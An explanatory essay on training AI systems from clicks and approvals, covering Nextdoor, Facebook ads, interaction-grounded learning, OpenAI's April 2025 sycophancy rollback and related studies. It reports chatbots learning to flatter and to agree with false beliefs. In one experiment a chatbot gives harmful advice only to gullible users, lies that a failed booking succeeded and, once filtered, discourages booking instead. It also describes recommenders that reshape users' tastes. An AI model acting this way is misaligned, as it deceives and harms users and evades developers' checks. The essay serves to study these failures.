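The reward model scored the best of five ChatGPT lines 42% higher on average than a single line, but in the live test, choosing from five lines was not clearly better than choosing from two. Zeng and colleagues suggest that noise in the test could be responsible. Another reason may be that some of the higher scores came from the reward model's mistakes.

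They also tried training a generator on the winning lines. The reward model scored 84% of its lines at least as high as the copied ones, but most of those were identical to the copied ones. The generator had mainly learned to copy, because copied lines had won in 60% of the training examples.

### Checking every day

Users' tastes and the posts can change, so Nextdoor compared the reward model's predictions with new clicks every day. One group of users received the copied line and another received ChatGPT's, whatever the model predicted. If the model's accuracy in predicting which line would get more clicks fell by more than 10%, Nextdoor retrained it on the new data.

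The reward model did not control what these two groups saw, so Nextdoor kept getting evidence about subject lines it would otherwise have stopped sending. But both groups received some lines that the model predicted would do worse. Nextdoor could not tell from the check whether tastes or posts had changed, but retraining is a reasonable response to either.

However, the check did not correct individual decisions. The system scored each post once and kept the result, even if later clicks favoured the other line. Zeng and colleagues suggest scoring posts again each day.

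### One answer for everybody

Scoring each post once kept costs down because Nextdoor could use the same result for all 600 or so emails. It also meant that everyone who received the reward model's choice got the same subject line. The model has no information about the recipient, so it predicts which line will attract more clicks from a population, and a particular person may prefer the other one.

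Suppose 1,000 people will receive an email. Sixty would click only if it had line A, 40 would click only if it had line B, and 900 would ignore both. The model should choose A for everyone, which gets 60 clicks instead of 40, even though A is the wrong line for 40 people. A system that matched the line to each person's taste could get 100 clicks.

Click rates alone can't show whether choosing a line for each person would get more clicks than showing everyone the same one. The 40 people who would click on B might all be among the 60 who would click on A, and then A would be at least as good as B for everyone. Each person in an A/B test sees only one of the two lines, so the totals are the same whether or not the two groups overlap this way.

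Zeng and colleagues list personalisation as future work. It would take many more answers per person, because someone who clicks on 5% of her emails provides at most 0.29 bits of information per email. Averaging over hundreds of people gives a much clearer signal, but only about the group's preferences.

### Advertising text on Facebook

Meta's researchers had far more clicks and used them to change the generator itself. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps advertisers rewrite their ads. A bookshop might enter an invitation to visit at the weekend, and a language model suggests several other versions. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them or select up to five versions in total. Facebook then favours the versions that perform best.

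Before the tool existed, advertisers were testing several versions of ads they had written themselves. Jiang and colleagues took versions with at least 2,000 views and paired those that had the same image, title and intended audience and differed only in their main text. The text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. They then trained a reward model to score texts by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the resulting pairs, of which there were about 7 million.

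Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse than the pairwise one at ranking similar texts. At Nextdoor, the model that judged one line at a time did slightly better than the pairwise one. The results probably differ because of the labels. A raw click rate depends heavily on the image, the audience and the type of business, and Lee, Kim and colleagues showed that pairwise training can cancel out effects of this kind. Nextdoor's "yes" and "no" labels already came from comparisons within a single post, so few of these effects remained.

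The finished reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Noise may account for some of the errors. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets about 60 clicks. A text with the same number of views and a true click rate 5% higher, or 3.15%, will get more clicks only about 61% of the time. The pairs may also be less fair than Nextdoor's, because Facebook's testing tool looks for the best version while the ad is running, so the people who see one version may differ from those who see another.

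### The penalised objective

The next step used PPO with the objective from Branwen's music experiment, plus a penalty on length. It adjusted the generator to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) − α·length(y).

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is a rewritten version. As before, r is the reward model's score, and the middle term penalises the adjusted generator π for drifting from the original, ρ. The last term subtracts α for each token, because without this penalty the generator tended to write overly long texts.

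We can work out what a perfectly trained generator would do. At the optimum, the whole expression must have the same value for every possible text. If one text had a higher value than another, the generator could raise the average by moving a little probability towards it. Setting the values equal gives

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)·e^((r(x, y) − α·length(y))/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The generator starts from its original probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the score. Soft best-of-N uses the same kind of factor, with λ in place of 1/β.

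A small β can make a weak prediction greatly change what the generator writes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% chance of being preferred corresponds to a score gap of 0.28. Suppose two texts of equal length have this gap, and the original generator is equally likely to write either. If β is 1, the adjusted generator writes the higher-scoring text 1.3 times as often as the other. If β is 0.1, the ratio rises to 17, although the evidence that people prefer that text is no stronger.

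Jiang and colleagues ran into over-optimisation during training, where the reward score kept rising but the texts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose which stage of training to take the generator from, they monitored it with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to judge a small number of texts. The second reward model can reveal mistakes that the first one learned from its particular training pairs, but it can't correct for a misleading signal in the clicks, since both models learned from clicks.

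### The live test

Jiang and colleagues tested the new generator, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024. They randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an earlier generator trained only to imitate selected ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions.

The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from a little under 1% to about 13%, so clicks probably increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. These figures are adjusted for differences between the advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. Without that adjustment, the increase was about 13%.

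The increase may be due to more ad versions as well as better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. More versions give Facebook more chances to find one that attracts clicks.

Jiang and colleagues take the extra versions as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions. An advertiser who selects a suggestion or passes over it gives something close to an approval bit, usually after reading the text. The reward model was not trained on these decisions. Jiang and colleagues say a future version could weight a text's click rate by the chance that the advertiser will select it.

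A bookshop usually advertises to make sales, and clicks are only a substitute for them. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure precisely. If one click in 20 leads to a purchase, 60 clicks produce only three purchases, too few to compare two texts. But a text that attracts more clicks from people who buy nothing will still get a higher reward.

### What a click mixes together

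People click out of curiosity or because they expect something useful, and these motives can lead them to choose different subject lines. The copied line about Papillion breaks off before it mentions chickens, so a curious recipient has to open the email to find out what the petition is for. ChatGPT's line mentions them, so people who don't care about chickens can skip the email, and Nextdoor loses their clicks. Zeng and colleagues think people avoided ChatGPT's line because it looked like marketing. Both explanations fit the 56% figure.

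A subject line can be so useful that it makes a click unnecessary. A neighbour who reads "Keep your cars locked at all times" has the whole message and may follow the advice without clicking, but the reward model would count this as a rejection.

Clicks also depend on position, because people can't click on something they haven't noticed:

P(click) = P(notices) × P(clicks, given that they notice).

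Suppose 80% of people notice a post at the top of a feed and 5% of those click on it, while 40% notice a post further down and 8% of those click. The top post has a click rate of 4% and the lower one 3.2%, even though people who noticed the lower post were more likely to want it. A/B tests on emails avoid most of this problem because random assignment gives both subject lines equally good positions on average. But these tests can't remove the effect of curiosity, which comes from the subject line itself.

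Accidental clicks make real differences look smaller. If two lines have intended click rates of 3% and 3.4%, the ratio is 1.13. If another 2% of recipients click on each line by accident, the rates become 5% and 5.4%. The ratio falls to 1.08, and Nextdoor would discard the pair as a near tie.

Nextdoor's gains in sessions and weekly active users are somewhat more convincing than a gain in clicks alone, because the subject line affects them less directly. But a person who follows a link out of curiosity also starts a session. Nextdoor could measure usefulness more directly by asking a few people who had read a post whether they were glad they opened it.

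### Learning what each person's signals mean

Different people can also mean different things by the same action. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues point out in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) that people use implicit signals to express anything from satisfaction to active dislike. One reader may spend five minutes on a post because she enjoys it, and another because she is writing an angry reply. A recommender that gives clicks and reading time the same weights for everyone will get some users' preferences wrong.

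In interaction-grounded learning, a program tries to work out what the signals mean without anyone labelling them. In each round, it observes a context x, such as the reader and the time of day, and takes an action a, such as showing her an article. It then receives feedback y, which might include clicks, scrolling and reading time, but it never observes the reward r, which here is whether the article satisfied her. The program learns a decoder, which estimates the reward from the feedback, and a policy, which chooses actions that should lead to higher reward.

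*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) proves that this can succeed under three assumptions:

- the feedback contains information about the hidden reward;
- once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action;
- random actions have a low expected reward.

To see why the last assumption matters, suppose a reader makes one of two gestures after each article, G or H, and the program does not know what either means. She makes gesture G after 80% of the articles that satisfy her and 10% of the others. If a share s of the articles satisfy her, the share followed by G is

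0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.7s.

The program can therefore satisfy her more often by choosing articles that make her use gesture G more. But it might instead treat H as the sign of satisfaction, and would then learn to show her articles she dislikes.

Knowing that random articles rarely satisfy her resolves this. If they satisfy her 10% of the time, G follows 17% of random articles and H follows 83%. The program could raise G to as much as 80% by choosing better articles, but it could raise H to at most 90%, by choosing articles that always disappointed her. G has far more room to increase, so it must be the sign of satisfaction.

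The second assumption is hard to defend for clicks. A teasing headline attracts clicks whether or not the article is good, so the 80% and 10% in the example would vary between articles. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. This allows for a headline that attracts extra clicks from everybody, but not for a reader who clicks on nearly everything, because the reader is part of the context.

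Maghakian and colleagues deal with such readers by learning different reward functions for different users. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) provides the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for this case. Regret, the total reward that the program loses by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

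These algorithms estimate the reward by inverse kinematics, inferring which action led to the feedback. Suppose articles affect a reader's signals only through her satisfaction. If the program can identify from those signals which of two articles she has just seen, the two articles must satisfy her to different degrees. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to decisions with several steps, such as a session in which each article affects what the reader wants next.

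However, the assumptions don't require the hidden reward to be satisfaction. Suppose random posts seldom make a person angry, and she behaves in a recognisable way when one does. Anger could then meet the same three conditions, and the program might learn to make her angry. The guarantees would still hold, but for anger instead of satisfaction. Asking her directly, even occasionally, would help expose the mistake.

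### Facebook's questions about reasons

Facebook already let people answer directly. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced two options on posts, "Show more" and "Show less", and choosing between them gives one bit of feedback about one post. Facebook later renamed the options "Interested" and "Not interested".

Since October 2026, Facebook may follow either answer with questions about what the person liked or disliked, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). People can also write what they want to see more or less of in their own words, and add or remove topics from the interests that Facebook has inferred. The controls are part of a feature called Your Algorithm, which Meta first launched for Instagram's short videos in December 2025. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*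 (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta uses large language models to interpret the requests, and that the company says recommendations adapt within the same session.

Knowing why someone rejected a post helps the system decide which of its estimates to change. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a long, sarcastic video about local football might object to its length, tone, subject or poster, or she may have seen it before. Her button press provides at most one bit of information. If the five reasons are equally likely, learning which one applies adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If she says the video was too long, Facebook can show her fewer long videos without also showing her less football.

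Written requests can cover posts that the person has never seen. Someone whose feed contains nothing about gardening has no gardening posts to approve, but she can ask for some. She can also set conditions, such as no football results until she has watched the match. Conveying that condition would take many approvals and rejections, and the system might still not recognise it.

Requests can be ambiguous too. "Less politics" could mean fewer posts about elections or fewer arguments between friends, and it does not specify how much less. People may also be wrong about their reasons, or change their minds as they see more examples, as some of the graders in *Who Validates the Validators?* did.

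A harder problem arises when someone's requests and clicks conflict. For example, she might ask for less celebrity gossip and then click on the next gossip post she sees. If the system adjusts her weights after every click, a few clicks could cancel her request, but if it treats the request as permanent, it could miss a change in her taste. The system could ask her again. If she still wants less gossip, it should treat her clicks on gossip as weaker evidence of approval.

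## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal in April 2025

ChatGPT also collects direct feedback, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with an added reward based on this feedback. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what had happened in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025.

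### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and other early signs that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

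The faulty version complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. This behaviour mattered more because many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had begun asking it for very personal advice.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe replies. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

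Before the release, offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to prepared prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the new version because of the good results with users.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery gets undeserved approval in training, it will probably get it in the test too.

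Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, adds that the winning version was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, writes that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

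### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The rollback restored more balanced replies, so something in the update had caused the sycophancy. But because the rollback reversed all the changes at once, OpenAI could not tell from it which ones mattered. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs-up data had "likely" amplified the problem. Memory made some cases worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

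OpenAI had been more definite in its first statement, where it said the cause was too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not report an experiment that isolates the cause in either statement. It could have trained a version with every change except the thumbs-up reward and compared its sycophancy with that of the full update.

A simple example shows how a useful extra reward could do this. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point from a flattering reply and the thumbs-up reward adds 2. If the thumbs-up reward has 20% of the weight, flattery changes the total by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2, or −0.4 points. At 40%, flattery adds 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage it. The switch happens at one third, so a modest change in weight can be enough to make training encourage flattery.

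*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes specific faults that developers at Meta found in thumbs-up data from its social chatbots. People often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions that might have led to better answers. These findings make OpenAI's suspicion more plausible, although they come from a different product.

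### Why flattery can pay better than usefulness

Suppose a reply's appeal is its usefulness plus half its flattery, so the person cares twice as much about usefulness. The generator's original replies vary little in usefulness, because better answers are hard to write, but they vary a lot in flattery. If both qualities are independent and normally distributed, the formula for a perfectly trained generator, which multiplies each text's probability by e^(r/β), raises the average of each quality by

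weight × variance / β.

The table shows the result when β is 1 and the reward r is the reply's appeal.

| | Usefulness | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in appeal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance in the original replies | 0.25 | 4 |
| Change in the average after training | +0.25 | +2 |
| Resulting change in appeal | +0.25 | +1 |

A reply that would have been at the person's threshold now has an appeal 1.25 above it, which raises its chance of approval from 50% to 78%. Flattery accounts for four fifths of the gain in appeal. If each unit of flattery also does 0.25 units of harm that she notices only later, the extra harm is 0.5, twice the gain in usefulness.

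A more accurate preference simulator would not help, because this one already predicts her approval perfectly and leaves no selection error to correct. A cruder simulator that did not capture her taste for flattery would have given flattery a weight of 0, and training would have made the replies slightly more useful without making them more flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for reward models trained on pairwise choices. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and ask how often the chatbot agrees with it. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply has a reward g higher than every reply that corrects the user. If the original chatbot agrees with probability p, the trained one agrees with probability

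p·e^(g/β) / (p·e^(g/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 62% of the time, which corresponds to a g of 0.5, and the original chatbot agrees 20% of the time. The trained chatbot then agrees 29% of the time with β at 1 and 65% of the time with β at 0.25. Collecting more ratings would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

The formula also shows that training amplifies a habit the chatbot already has. If p is close to zero, a small reward for agreement changes very little.

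Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others, so optimising for a learned reward can also reduce sycophancy.

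They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since someone with a false belief may reward a chatbot for confirming it. They don't test this, but a thumbs-up usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Bad advice for the few who reward it

A personal simulator can make flattery harder to notice. Suppose flattery adds 2 to a reply's appeal for 2% of users and subtracts 1 for everyone else. On average it subtracts 0.94, so a generator trained on one score for everybody will avoid it. A generator with a separate score for each person will flatter only the 2%. If a tester reads one conversation from each of 100 random users, there is a 13% chance that none of them contains flattery. The users who are flattered like it, so they are unlikely to complain.

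Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a chatbot can learn to do this without a separate model of each person. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. These simulated users talked about personal problems or politics, wanted to make a booking, or were considering something risky.

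The ratings came from the simulated users' reactions, with a thumbs-up for especially good conversations and a thumbs-down for especially bad ones. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, which doesn't require paired replies. They then collected ratings of the new version's conversations and trained it again, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

At first, all the simulated users tended to reward bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It supported harmful habits, left out the risks of dangerous choices and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the tool failed but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

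Williams and colleagues then varied the share of users who rewarded bad advice in the conversations about personal problems. The background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful replies only to them. It also learned to do this when the background information did not describe them as gullible. In the experiments where every user rewarded bad behaviour, larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned it too.

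The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers designed the users' reactions so that harmful replies would earn approval, and they acknowledge that this made the conversations about risky choices unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real people would reward bad advice. But it suggests that a product with hundreds of millions of users could have a serious problem even if very few of them reward such advice.

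### Safeguards in the experiment

One safeguard was to keep mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. The chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

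Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users had rewarded bad advice, the scores were the same as before training. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. A developer would be more likely to find it by examining conversations like those used in training, especially those with unusually high approval.

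Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### When the content changes the taste

So far, the generator has exploited a fixed taste, but what people see can also change what they like. Suppose a reader approves 60% of articles about local history and 40% of articles about celebrities, but her approval rate for celebrity articles will rise to 85% after she has read 20 of them. Over 100 articles, a program that always sends local history can expect 60 approvals. One that always sends celebrity articles can expect 8 approvals from the first 20 and 68 from the other 80, for a total of 76.

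A program that considers only the next answer will choose local history, while one that plans for all 100 will choose celebrity news because it predicts that her taste will change. Its predictions may be correct at every step, and her approval rate will go up, but neither shows that she would have wanted her taste to change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In each of ten rounds, a recommender offered a selection of items and the user picked one. The user's tastes then shifted towards tastes that the expected recommendations would satisfy more easily. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so the recommender could do better by steering people towards those tastes.

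The researchers compared recommenders that planned for one round with recommenders that planned for many. They measured how well the chosen items suited users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations were a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
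|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one round ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many rounds ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many rounds ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored best on the users' current tastes and worst on the other two measures. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of all three, so we would expect it to do well on the other two, but it lost about 30% of the score on current tastes.

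Carroll and colleagues could train such a recommender without knowing the users' true tastes, by fitting a user model to past choices and training on that model. The recommender's combined score was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, they had to assume that they knew how people with a given taste choose among items, and they deliberately built a setting in which a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. The penalty also discourages changes people might welcome, such as discovering an interest in gardening.

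### Giving thumbs-up less influence

Developers can subtract a penalty for flattery from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often. In the example where agreement earns an extra 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5. This brings the chatbot's rate of agreement back to 20%, but not below it.

The penalty requires a program that detects agreement, which is hard to spot when a reply merely accepts the user's framing. Training may also favor replies that avoid the penalty because of the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

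Meta chose to rely less on predictions of users' behaviour. A reward model trained on user traffic rated V12, one version of Meta's social chatbot, above the previous version 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, one measure of engagement was almost unchanged and another fell by 2.9%.

After this failure, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies for training data, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They also aimed to keep each new version's win rate, as judged by the reward models, below 65%. Engagement increased again in the next three versions. This suggests that the limits helped with over-optimisation, but other things changed too, and higher engagement does not show that flattery fell.

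### Asking later

Another remedy is to change when people give their ratings. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, argues that affirming replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations but can conflict with people's long-term interests. After the April update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

In the earlier example, suppose people rate each reply a month later, when they have noticed the harm and no longer enjoy the flattery. The weight on flattery changes from 0.5 to −0.25. Training then lowers average flattery by 1 instead of raising it by 2, and still raises usefulness by 0.25. But fewer people will answer a month later. If one person in ten responds, the developer needs ten times as many conversations to get the same number of ratings.

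Feedback collected later doesn't always reflect more careful judgement. People who tried HH were more likely to return daily, so rewarding return visits might have encouraged the same behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' results show a further risk: a system rewarded for long-term satisfaction may change what satisfies people. Asking people whether advice turned out well is therefore safer than counting how often they return, though their standards may have changed too.

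Some evidence suggests that people don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions on topics such as investments, donations and public policy. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. After each decision, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

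These differences are small. People also gave the ratings immediately, so the ratings aren't evidence about delayed feedback. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's initial inclination than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may be close to the level of flattery people like best. If so, approval training would tend to keep them there.

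### Testing for flattery before release

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI reported improvements after this. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, it gave the main model an average sycophancy score of 0.052 on prepared prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. These results do not show which changes helped, and some of the improvement may be specific to the kinds of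 conversation OpenAI chose to test.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no comparable improvement across the industry. They sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. They counted arguments in advice about fairly ordinary decisions, while OpenAI used prompts meant to provoke bad replies, so obvious flattery could have become rarer even if advice remained one-sided.

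One-sided advice can still be useful. In the experiment, people with opposite inclinations made more similar decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap did not clearly grow or shrink. In these tasks, the main harm from the extra flattery was that people lost the benefit of hearing other considerations. The experiment did not cover people in distress, for whom validation could be more dangerous.

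### Flattery from earlier stages of training

Correcting the approval signal will not remove sycophancy that a model has already learned. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

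Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy originate at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of open models. Even the versions trained only to predict text gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user simply objected to it, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more readily.

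The two studies' results partly conflict, since the text-prediction models that Yang and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers after an objection. The wording of the objections may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, some with justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection without a reason. Neither study isolates the effect of users' own thumbs-up ratings, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's suspicion about its April 2025 update to a chatbot that had already gone through all these stages.

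*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist objections can also make it worse at revising its answers for good reasons. A chatbot that never gave way would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always wrong. Release tests should therefore include users who are right, and check that the chatbot accepts their corrections.

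## Christiano's proposal for agents that act on predicted approval

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed an agent that chooses actions by predicting how much a person would approve of them. His essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on the website Arbital, imagines an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal, by contrast, rewarded replies that people liked on the spot.

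For the article writer, each draft is a possible action, the reader is the overseer, and a preference simulator supplies the estimates. A program that writes twenty drafts and sends the highest-scoring one follows Christiano's rule if its simulator predicts what the reader would say after, for example, an hour of thinking and checking. A simulator trained on quick answers she gave over breakfast would predict her quick answers instead.

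She would rarely spend that hour, because most of the ratings are hypothetical. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once, and the rule can use the ratings he would give if he had assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time. Even so, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would reject a brilliant move if Hugh could not see its point. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to explore next. The article writer could likewise predict the reader's opinion of each step in its research, and many careful small decisions might produce a better article than she could write herself.

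### Why approval might be safer than a goal

The usual alternative is to give an agent a goal, such as keeping the reader well informed, and let it find the best way to achieve it. Somebody then has to define "well informed" correctly in advance. A capable agent with a slightly wrong definition would have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, since correction would interfere with its goal.

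An approval-directed agent does not need such a definition. When something unforeseen happens, it does what the overseer would approve of. Changing its own program is also an action, so it lets an engineer retrain it if the overseer would approve. If she would prefer a program that nobody could modify, the same rule would lead it to resist the engineer.

Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh approved of hiding it. ChatGPT's April 2025 update fits this only partly. People soon noticed the problem, but the replies were flattering, not just careless.

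The way the overseer rates risky actions also affects which action the program chooses. Suppose it must choose between a draft that accuses a councillor of taking a bribe and a more cautious draft. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the accusation is false, and expects the overseer to discover the truth when she checks. If she gives 1 to whichever draft turns out better and 0 to the other, the accusation has an expected rating of 0.99 and the cautious draft 0.01. If she gives 1 to a true accusation, 0.995 to the cautious draft and 0 to a false accusation, the cautious draft has the higher expected rating, 0.995 compared with 0.99.

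Christiano illustrates this point with the example of a bridge that might collapse. He also suggests a second remedy, that Hugh should rate risky behaviour badly even when it turns out well. A reader who can only approve or reject needs this second remedy because she can't express a small penalty for caution. She should reject an accusation that the program has not checked, even if it is true.

### Predicting a judgement or collecting approvals

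Let y₁ be 1 if the reader approves today's draft and 0 if she rejects it, and let y₂ to y₃₀ record her answers over the rest of the month. A program that maximises approval over the month chooses today's draft x to maximise

E[y₁ + y₂ + … + y₃₀ | x],

where E means the expected value. Such a program can gain by changing her taste, as in the earlier example of local history and celebrity articles. Christiano's rule considers only her judgement of x, so a program following it would keep sending local history, which she currently prefers.

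*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same problem with causal diagrams. It proposes rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of a person's preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. Changing her opinions then has no effect on the reward.

This works only if the model predicts what the person would have clicked on before earlier posts changed her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if shown on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers usually fit such models to past behaviour, which can bring back the incentive. Suppose the article writer refits its simulator every month. If January's celebrity articles change the reader's answers, February's simulator will score such articles higher, and a program that plans across both months can gain from this.

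Removing a recommender's incentive to change people's tastes does not stop those tastes from changing. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive made users' preferences change less, but they still drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often. An accurate recommender often shows people their favourite topics, so it can narrow their tastes even when it isn't optimizing for that.

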